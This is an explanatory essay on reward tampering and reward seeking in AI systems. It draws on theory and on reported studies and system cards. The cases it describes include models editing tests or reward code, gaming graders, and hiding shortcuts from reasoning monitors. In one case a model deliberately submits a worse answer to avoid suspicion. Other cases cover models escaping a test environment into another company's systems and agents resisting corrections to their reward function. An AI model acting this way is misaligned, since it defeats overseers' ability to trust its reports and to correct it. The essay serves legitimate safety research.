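Most of the arguments so far describe an agent that chooses its actions to get a high score, but training may not produce agents like that. A training algorithm uses the score to strengthen the behaviour that came before it, and the resulting system might not care about the score or even receive it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) developed this point into an objection to much of the theory of reward tampering.

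### What does reward do to the system it trains?

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Ana's assistant would qualify if it reliably wrote a 1 into the register and left a supplier unpaid when it could have paid the supplier and received a 0. Turner doesn't expect training to usually produce reward optimizers.

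Turner's essay is about *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward only determines the adjustment. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting that the system must like it.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press adjusts the robot's neural network. The network is processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so the adjustment strengthens the habits that led the robot to put the trash away. The robot may later learn what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has led it to choose actions for the sake of these adjustments.

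Turner argues that developers who select networks for high reward won't necessarily get networks that pursue it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people don't pursue that above everything else. Selection also can't single out one aim when several would earn the same reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours networks that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

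Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the most rewarding policy, but they assume that the agent explores far more than real agents do. If Ana's assistant tries to edit the register once in a million tasks and trains on 10,000, there is a 99% chance that training never rewards the edit. Turner adds that an intelligent robot that cared about trash would deliberately avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would change what it cared about and leave the trash on the floor.

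None of this rules out tampering. The small agents in simulated worlds came across it by accident, and the reward strengthened it. For such cases, Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it. Quintin Pope, quoted in a footnote to Turner's essay, says an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. So an agent with no interest in reward could still have a reason to seize the input channel.

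### How could a model come to care about its grader?

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replied to Turner's argument by suggesting that people avoid the word "reward". An agent that must learn its goal as it acts has to treat some of its observations as evidence about that goal. The evidence might be the on-screen score in an unfamiliar video game, or a person typing "perfect, that's great" to a chatbot. It always reaches the agent by some physical route, and the agent can interfere with that route whether or not anyone calls the evidence a reward.

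He also doubts that a system that wasn't trying to get reward could collect far more of it than any person could. He considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually lived. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to change human instincts. A training algorithm with a model of the world could instead test a policy in imagined situations of this kind and correct the policy before they arose.

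Cohen's and Turner's positions are closer than they look, because Cohen thinks that saying a chess program is convinced reward comes from winning means the same as saying it just wants to win. They disagree about how strongly training ties a system to its task. Cohen thinks a strong tie would take an enormous bias in favour of the task, while Turner expects it to form in the ordinary course of learning. Cohen's argument works best for agents that keep learning their goals from feedback. Language models mostly receive no reward while they are working, but they see instructions, test results and users' reactions, and they can sometimes change what produces them.

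Language models weaken another step in Turner's argument. The robot had no thoughts about its button that training could strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about graders and rewards when its reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of this earlier training. He has since accepted that it makes the pursuit of reward more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect standard training to produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

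If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will check, and this improves its score, training will probably make it do so more often. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which highly rewarding a behaviour also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. Thinking about the grader is also useful in almost every task. In a mixture of 100 equally common kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened in about 1% of episodes, while thinking about the grader could help in all of them. Turner raises this possibility in an essay, but replies that broad training equally favours systems that simply do the tasks.

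Neither side has shown how large these effects are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Three motives for the same edit

Suppose a language model changes a test so that its faulty program passes. It might do this from habit, because training rewarded similar edits, without considering who is grading. It might want a passing result from whatever judge it believes is present. Or it might want the reward itself, the number the training algorithm uses, and be willing to give up the passing result to get it. "Want" here is shorthand for a pattern in what the model would choose if its circumstances changed.

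| Change in circumstances | Habit | Wants a passing result | Wants the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the grader now penalises such edits | Keeps editing | Stops | Stops |
| It believes nobody will grade or reward the work | Keeps editing | Has no reason to edit | Has no reason to edit |
| It can have a pass or a high reward, but not both | Does whatever is familiar | Takes the pass | Takes the reward |

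Only the last row distinguishes the second motive from the third. An engineer could create this choice in Ana's office by disconnecting the wire. An assistant that wanted a passing result would still try to get Ana to press the key, while one that wanted the reward would lose interest in the key and turn to the register.

A model could also pursue either of these as a means to something else. For example, it might aim for high scores during training so that its developers don't change its goals. When a grader is present, such a model behaves like one that values the scores for their own sake.

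Counting how often a model hacks its reward doesn't show whether it was trying to get reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, taking unintended actions that earn high reward, from *reward seeking*, working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A language model could seek reward without hacking if it noticed that it could fake a test, reasoned that a grader would probably catch it, and solved the problem honestly instead. The same model would cheat if it expected to fool the grader.

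A model's written reasoning is useful but limited evidence. "This will get a high reward" can be a loose way of saying "this will do the job well", and a belief about the grader can affect a model's actions without appearing in that reasoning.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its own reward. They trained a version of Claude on a sequence of tasks in which the available way of cheating became more serious:

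1. The model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views.
2. It could earn reward by flattering a user's work.
3. It could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.
4. It could edit the code that calculated its reward.

The first two tasks reward the model for influencing the judge. Altering the checklist is input tampering, and editing the code is reward function tampering. The researchers used the last task only as a test, so training had never rewarded the model for changing its reward code.

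The model changed the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, or under 0.2%. A model that had not gone through the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials. A narrow habit can't fully explain this result, because something the model learned from flattery and checklists carried over to an action it had not practised. But the model could easily have changed the code and rarely did, which fits Turner's view better than the view that the model was searching for ways to raise its reward.

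We can't treat the 0.2% rate as an estimate for other models. Denison and colleagues deliberately trained their model to cheat, which would raise the rate, but the model was also much less capable than current ones.

### Reward hacking in the models of 2025

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had exploited its evaluation in about 30% of runs on one set of research engineering tasks. On a larger set of software tasks, the rate was under 1%. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Similarly, agents in the simulated rooms tampered more readily when the means of tampering lay along their normal route.

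These runs included both tampering and gaming. In some, o3 interfered with the measurement of its program's speed, which is tampering. In others, it submitted a stored answer it had found, so the scoring worked as designed but on work the model hadn't done. That is closer to gaming, although the model obtained the answer improperly. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no in all ten trials. The model could therefore have recognised the behaviour as unwanted, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

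In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied the wider effects of this behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that had known weaknesses. The model learned to cheat, sometimes by tampering with what the testing software reported. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

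When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated there, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Both versions earned reward through similar actions, so the reward alone can't explain why one became so much worse. This supports Turner's claim that the effect of a reward depends on what the network is processing when the reward arrives. It also suggests that habitual tampering can be dangerous even if the model has no interest in the reward, because the habit may come with a broader tendency to misbehave.

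### What if the model's beliefs about its grader change?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test that distinguishes habit from the other two motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as established facts. They couldn't simply state the preferences in the instructions, because some models recognised this as a test and reasoned about which answer the testers would reward. In one case, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders wanted this.

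A second difficulty was that a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and then adopt the behaviour to please the users. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted a behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

(rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it) − (rate when leadership wants it).

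The gap is near zero if the model acts purely from habit, positive if it sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with its developer.

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right authority every time. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of task.

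They then applied the test to *checkpoints* (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that trained capabilities without any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its programming work only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader wants the task completed | Breaks it if the grader wants honesty | Gap |
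|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Breaking the promise leaves the input channel intact, so this task doesn't measure tampering, but it does show that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The gap between conditions is more informative than the individual rates, because the documents may have made the models think more about honesty in both conditions. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

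The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their preferences between users, leadership and European law changed little. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. A growing preference for cheating would be hard to square with this result, since using either kind of quotation mark isn't cheating.

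Training in reward hacking raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Models that show the same kind of behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how much attention they give the grader.

We don't know how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Meinke, who worked on the original study, says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward seeking. That may be true of the most advanced models, but the Olmo result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model reward seeking.

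The test also can't distinguish a model whose goal is a passing result from one whose goal is the reward. The documents describe what the grader rewards, so both models would follow them. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer a pass without the reward and the reward without a pass, as in the disconnected-wire case.

### How do the models of 2026 behave?

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from developers' *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, including some from the models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal activity related to graders grew over training. When they suppressed this activity, the model's behaviour changed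 and its training reward fell. This indicates that the activity was helping to produce the rewarded behaviour, which makes it stronger evidence than a remark in the model's reasoning.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one form of cheating, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the model gained information it wasn't supposed to have but didn't alter the scoring.

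The system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Using the answers was gaming, but making the solution worse resembles input tampering because it was an attempt to control what a human reviewer would conclude from the score. A habit of copying answers wouldn't by itself explain why the model took a possible reviewer into account.

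In the most serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in isn't tampering in itself, since entering another company's systems doesn't alter a score or what a grader sees. OpenAI describes it as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Meinke argues that it shows the danger of reward seeking, because training had surely never rewarded a break-in of this kind. That is a reason to doubt that the models were repeating a narrow habit learned in training, but a model determined to solve the task by any means might have done the same without thinking about a grader.

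The latest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the same on a benchmark that tempts models to take shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

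The improvement depends partly on whether the model expects a test. In one task, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 behaved much as it would if it were acting out of habit. Fable 5.2 behaved more like a model that adjusts to its judge, although it might also have read the line as clarifying what people wanted. The work took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

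Fable 5.2 sometimes hid its cheating well enough that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms. The model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences mattered. The shortcuts may have been gaming, but a false description of the work is input tampering if a judge relies on it.

### When the penalty falls on the explanation

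Developers can read a model's reasoning for signs of a hack, which makes the reasoning another part of the input channel. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally based a penalty for shortcuts partly on the model's written reasoning during a training run. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

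Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

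If we treat the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 but only about 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen hacking fall by about 10% when it had actually risen by 26%.

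The hacks themselves could have been either gaming or tampering. Training penalized reasoning that mentioned a hack, so such reasoning became rarer, as Turner's account of reward would predict. This works like input tampering, because the supervisor relies on the reasoning to see what the model is doing, and training made it less informative.

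## Can the objective be tied to the person instead of the signal?

Designers could choose an objective that a false signal doesn't satisfy. Detectors and penalties, by contrast, leave the gain from tampering in place and try to keep the agent from getting it. Researchers have worked out two ways to change the objective. One makes the agent judge the future by its current reward function, which removes the gain from rewriting the function. The other computes reward from the agent's model of the world, which can remove the gain from falsifying the function's inputs.

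### Judging the future by today's reward function

According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering. He was designing "Gödel machines", hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. His solution, which Daniel Dewey and others also discussed, was to have the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*.

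At time *k*, a standard agent chooses the actions that maximize the expected value of

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over future steps and Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at step *t*. The redesigned agent maximizes

Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ).

Only a subscript has changed, but today's function now scores every future state. The agent can't change today's settings to suit itself, because they are already in place when it acts.

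Suppose Ana's assistant has ten tasks left and would earn her approval on eight of them. The current program writes 1 when a pulse arrives on the wire and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Total under the program in force at the time | Total under today's program |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 8 | 8 |
| Make the program always write 1, then do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Put a false pulse on the wire for each task, then do nothing | 10 | 10 |

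The rewritten program would write ten 1s for ten tasks without a pulse, but today's program gives those tasks a total of 0. False pulses still raise the total, because today's program counts them as real. The SmartVault had the same weakness, because a photograph in front of the camera could satisfy its standard of judgement even though that standard was fixed.

### Will the agent accept a correction?

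An agent of this kind gets a new objective whenever someone changes its reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour *time-inconsistent* and compare two ways for the agent to handle it when planning.

A *TI-considering* agent expects its later actions to follow whatever function is in force then. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its later actions will follow today's function, even though they won't if the function changes.

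For example, Ana's firm plans to install a stricter program that slows the assistant down, so that it wins five approvals a week instead of eight. Over the next ten weeks, a TI-considering assistant expects 50 points by today's standard if the change goes ahead and 80 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to stop the change. A TI-ignoring assistant expects 80 either way, so it doesn't have that reason.

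Everitt and colleagues state the general results as two claims. Under Claim 2, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Under Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function at all. The claims depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail in Ana's office | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
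| Private | The function's settings don't directly affect the world | Suppliers can read the program, so the assistant makes it more generous to win their cooperation | Claims 2 and 3 |
| State-based | The score for a future step depends on the state of the world, not on the function's settings at that step | The program awards a point for every day it stays unchanged | Claims 2 and 3 |
| Uninformative | The settings reveal nothing about how the world will develop | The assistant changes the program because Ana's reaction will tell it something useful | Claim 2 |

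In rocks and diamonds, the reward function starts out wrong, with rocks worth +1 and diamonds −1. The best TI-considering agent avoids both the user and the squares that hold the settings, so the mistake stays in place and the agent gathers rocks. The best TI-ignoring agent also leaves the settings alone, but it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds.

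Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as a form of reward tampering, so for a TI-considering agent the new objective replaces one tampering incentive with another. A TI-ignoring assistant is indifferent to updates, but it would also have no reason to protect its program from an accident or from a thief who wanted to change it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it is more important to protect the function or to let the user change it.

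Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, because it values an action on the assumption that the best available action will follow. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action that actually follows, may be naturally TI-considering.

### Caring about dogs in another room

To deal with false pulses and false screens, the objective has to depend on something other than what arrives through the input channel. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard starts from his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He judged from his mental model of the house that they were reasonably happy.

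He had built the model from his observations, but he cared about the dogs, so he wanted to avoid any delusion that would keep him from knowing how they were. He could still watch a film because he knew it was make-believe and didn't treat it as information about the real world.

Hibbard similarly proposes building agents that first learn a model of their environment from their actions and observations, and then compute utility from that model. In one example, the agent watches a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matched the switch, but it can also overwrite what it sees.

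If the agent doesn't tamper with its observations, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps its observations overwritten, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The score depends on the actual state of the switch, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations and leaves them alone.

Hibbard's general explanation for why such agents don't delude themselves is that they need accurate estimates. He notes that this need disappears in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with a good model needs no further observations. For many goals, there is a more direct reason. Suppose Ana's assistant is meant to get the suppliers paid and evaluates a plan to fill her screen with invented payments. Its model predicts that the screen will look convincing but the suppliers will remain unpaid, so the plan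 scores zero even if the assistant never needs to look at the screen again.

### What if the agent changes its own model?

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of this idea that they call *belief-based rewards*. An agent often summarises everything it has seen and done in a *belief state*, such as a list of probabilities for the possible states of its environment. Under this scheme, the reward function takes the belief state as input instead of the latest observation.

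The meaning of a belief state depends on the model that produced it. Suppose the assistant's model represents a 90% chance that a supplier has been paid as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function reads the first number as the chance of payment. Another model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If that model replaced the first, the same reward function would reward the assistant for leaving suppliers unpaid.

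The agent therefore has to judge future beliefs by its present model, so the earlier choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents applies here too. A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), while a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. A TI-considering assistant might resist retraining that would improve its forecasts, because the retraining could also change how its reward function evaluates them.

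### Can the reward function read the model?

The approach in Claim 9 removes the incentive for input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the task is done. Otherwise the agent can look for situations that produce belief states the function wrongly rewards.

Ana's assistant might have one entry in its model for "the bank sent the money" and another for "the records show that the bank sent the money". In a month with no forgery, the two entries always agree. If the reward function uses the second entry, forged records earn full reward, even though the model correctly represents them as forged. The human simulator in the SmartVault example fails in a similar way, because it answers with what a person would believe instead of what the predictor has inferred.

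In a later note, Hibbard says that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about inaccurate models, but the assistant with the forged records has an accurate model, and its designers have connected the reward to the wrong part of it.

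The model also has to contain the relevant fact. Predicting observations doesn't require a model to track whether a supplier was paid if nothing the assistant ever sees could depend on it. Everitt and colleagues are fairly optimistic about cases where the agent can eventually observe the truth. In the gridworld with fake pictures taped to the lens, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so tracking the real diamonds helps its model predict what it will see. A designer could also withhold reward until the model clearly shows that the task is done, which would give the agent an incentive to check.

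A suitable reward function exists in many cases. Everitt and colleagues point out that a function with access to the agent's full history could reward the agent only if it followed one specific successful plan. In the gridworld, that plan would be to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. But a designer who knew the plan could program the agent to carry it out directly. The practical problem is to recognise success without knowing in advance how the agent will achieve it.

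Taylor (2016) sketches one approach in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The task is to put a sandwich in a room. The designers first find out which state *G* the system's model is in when a person visibly puts one there. They then summarise each state *S* by a short list of numbers, φ(*S*), that is useful for predicting future observations, and set

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²,

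so that a state scores higher the closer its summary is to the summary of *G*.

Suppose the system instead puts a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks a person into pressing the "food" button. The readings match those for a real sandwich. But moving the camera would reveal the photograph, so the two states imply different future observations and their summaries should differ.

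A delusion box defeats this test, because every later observation could match the real thing. Taylor suggests also limiting how quickly the summary can change. Just before the system enters the box, it could still back out and see an empty table, so its summary is far from *G*'s, say 10 units away. If the summary can move only 2 units per step, it is still at least 8 units away just after entry. But a real sandwich can also arrive suddenly, so the limit can't be very tight, and a slow enough series of changes might get past it. Taylor presents the idea as needing more work.

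### From changing the wire to changing Ana

For Ana's assistant to serve her, its objective has to pick her out in its learned model. Hibbard's example of such an objective is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designer supplies a specification, such as a name, an address and some photographs, and an algorithm looks for something in the model that fits. The specification may match nothing, or more than one thing. If the assistant's information about Ana comes mainly through her account and her key, the algorithm might match "Ana" to a source of key presses.

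If the match is right and the reward function reads the model correctly, which kinds of interference raise the AI's score depends on what the objective counts.

| Interference | Objective: the register holds 1 | Objective: Ana approves | Objective: the suppliers are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 1 into the register | Pays | No gain | No gain |
| Putting a false pulse on the wire | Pays | No gain | No gain |
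| Threatening Ana until she presses the key | Pays | No gain, since she doesn't approve | No gain |
| Showing Ana invented payments | Pays | Pays | No gain |
| Flattering Ana until she stops checking | Pays | Pays | No gain |

If the objective is Ana's approval itself rather than what the register records, the assistant no longer gains by tampering with anything between Ana and the register. But it can still gain by manipulating Ana, because good bookkeeping is only one way to increase her approval. If its work can't meet her standards, for example, it can get her to lower them.

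An objective about the suppliers gives the AI nothing to gain by changing Ana's opinion, but she then has to specify good bookkeeping in full, which she wanted to avoid. She also loses some control, because if she later decides to hold back a disputed payment, the objective still counts the payment as good.

The designers could instead apply the first change of objective to Ana herself, so that the assistant evaluates a future by what Ana, as she is today, would think of it if she knew the facts. The assistant would then gain nothing by flattering her tomorrow, because only her present standards count. But people can have good reasons to change their standards, and a TI-considering assistant would have a reason to keep Ana from learning anything that might change hers, because its later self would follow the new ones.

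Everitt and colleagues describe another option, the *counterfactual reward function*. The agent works out what reward function the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and it optimises that function. For Ana, the harmless policy might be to send her the bank's records every day and do nothing else. Flattery is then useless, because the agent would not flatter her under that policy.

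This handles the problem of changing Ana better than the other proposals, but it can also make the assistant ignore her. Suppose the assistant's work uncovers a supplier who has been overcharging the firm, and Ana tells it to stop paying him. In the imagined history she never finds out and never gives the order, so the assistant may disregard it. The assistant also has to predict that history accurately, which can take a lot of computation.

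### Treating approval as evidence

In the proposals so far, the designers choose what the objective counts. An agent could instead start out unsure of what Ana wants and learn it from her ratings. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a design of this kind that Dewey published in 2011. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions and updates them as it gains experience. It judges each possible future by the functions it would consider likely if that future came about.

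This last step can reintroduce tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a chess example that also applies to Ana's office. Suppose paying an invoice on time is worth 0. The assistant assigns a probability of 2/3 that Ana would rate late payment −1, and 1/3 that she likes to hold on to the cash and would rate it +1.

- If the assistant pays late and leaves the channel alone, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than paying on time.
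- If it pays late and also rigs the channel to show a rating of +1, its learning rule takes the rating as proof of the second hypothesis. By that hypothesis, late payment is worth 1, so this plan looks best.

The assistant has steered itself towards the wishes that are easiest to satisfy. An agent that allowed for its own interference with the evidence couldn't mislead itself this way, but the simplest learning rule treats every rating as accurate. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, raises a broader concern about agents that learn their values "on the job". An agent's current values guide its actions, so it has many chances to influence which values it learns next.

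Everitt and Hutter respond by restricting the agent's actions. For each action, the agent forecasts both the rating it will see and the rating the person's real wishes would produce. It may take the action only if the two forecasts agree. Here the assistant is certain that it will see +1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that Ana would really rate late payment +1, so the rule forbids the plan. They prove that an agent under this rule acts to improve the state of the world according to its current idea of what the person wants, and has no incentive to falsify the evidence.

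In a small test with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where a false signal showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where the signal was accurate. To set up its forecasts, the designers had to tell it about two states where nobody had tampered with the signal.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also depends on which wishes the agent considers possible, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some utility functions may directly favour tampering. For example, if the assistant considers it possible that Ana wants the register to hold 1, then writing a 1 would satisfy her under that hypothesis.

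Everitt and colleagues analyse an approach called *direct learning*, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and people's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions like those for Claim 2, the agent's only instrumental goal in influencing the feedback is to make it more informative. In the rocks and diamonds example, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user is trustworthy.

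An agent that seeks information can also cause harm, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. And the designers have to specify how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relation from its data. A common assumption is that people act more or less rationally to get the task done. This may describe Ana's own key presses fairly well, but not presses the assistant has caused.

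### Does following a person ask for less?

These difficulties affect a wider choice between building an AI that follows a person and building one that has good values of its own. Paul Christiano has argued for a version of the first, the *approval-directed agent*, which takes the actions a person would rate highly. As Taylor summarises the case, when goals are too hard to write down and a system must learn them, it is difficult to be confident that it has learned our real goals and not similar-looking ones. In this argument, it may be relatively easy to formalise what a trusted person would approve of, given time to think, and to optimise for it without many bad side effects.

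*Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that Christiano's agent seeks approval for each action and doesn't plan to maximize approval overall. If Ana's assistant worked this way, it would propose the payment she would rate highest now, and it would gain nothing by making her easier to please next month. The short-horizon agents in the camera experiments had a similar protection. The same post lists two unsolved problems: how far to trust a learned model of the person's judgement, and how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead.

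The person also has to be able to judge the action. Taylor gives the example of a system that is meant to write novels but could copy one instead. Even an overseer more intelligent than the system might miss this, because copying a book and changing the wording is easier than detecting the copy. Christiano has suggested that a system should produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books it drew on. Nobody knows what a report would have to cover to reveal a kind of cheating that the system's designers hadn't thought of.

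### Is a strawberry already too hard?

Others think most of the difficulty comes earlier. Arbital's *Environmental goals* imagines training an AI to put an apricot on a plate by having a person press a reward button whenever an apricot is on the plate. The AI could make an easily produced fake that fools the person, take over the button, alter its own perception of button presses, or take control of the reward channel. The entry attributes all four failures to training that has taught the agent to want a perception.

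Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* examines what such an agent would learn. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry on a pedestal. The designers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry". But the labels come from a causal chain that runs from the fruit through the second person's eyes and judgement to her finger on the button. A concept from further along that chain should fit the labels better than "strawberry" does.

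Suppose the woman slips and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. If this is the only mistake in 1,000 cases, "strawberry" explains 999 of the labels, while "whatever gets the button pressed" explains all 1,000. A capable learner that looks for the best fit would learn the second concept. Early tests might not reveal this, because an AI that understood strawberries but not people would learn the right concept first. The second concept would become the better fit only once the AI understood the woman well enough.

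Basing the goal on a model of the world doesn't remove the problem. *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers a system that learns to recognise bridge-building from labelled examples, using its model of the physical situation instead of its camera images. It could reject a video of a bridge for the right reason, which is that nobody has built anything. But the hypothesis that the goal is "what humans labelled as bridge-building" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. More counterexamples can't rule it out, because people would have to label the same case both positive and negative.

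One way to distinguish the two hypotheses is to ask people about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, so the hypotheses imply different answers. But the system would have to describe the contents of its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

Arbital lists other approaches. A conservative system would stay close to the examples it has seen, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. A system could also ask people which concept they meant, but it would have to ask in words, because testing a plastic strawberry or pressing the button itself would always produce a result that supports the button press as the intended concept. Designers could forbid the learned concept from including a model of the person, although the system might still learn such a model in the form of a very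 complicated property of the fruit. The entry still describes the problem as possible to solve with machine learning.

### Do both aims face the same difficulty?

The strawberry task involves almost nothing about human values. If it is still hard to make an AI's objective refer to a strawberry, then a designer who chooses obedience over values faces the same difficulty, because Ana's approval is also something in the world that the AI knows only through signals.

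Approval may look like an easier target than the accounts because it is closer to the register. The designers have to get past the register, the wire and the key to reach Ana's judgement, and then past her judgement and her screen to reach the accounts. With approval as the target, her mistakes also don't make the labels wrong, because an approval based on a mistake is still an approval.

But the objective has this advantage because it counts approval she gives when the screen shows her something false. If the designers want the approval she would give knowing the facts, the objective has to refer to the accounts after all, as well as to her judgement.

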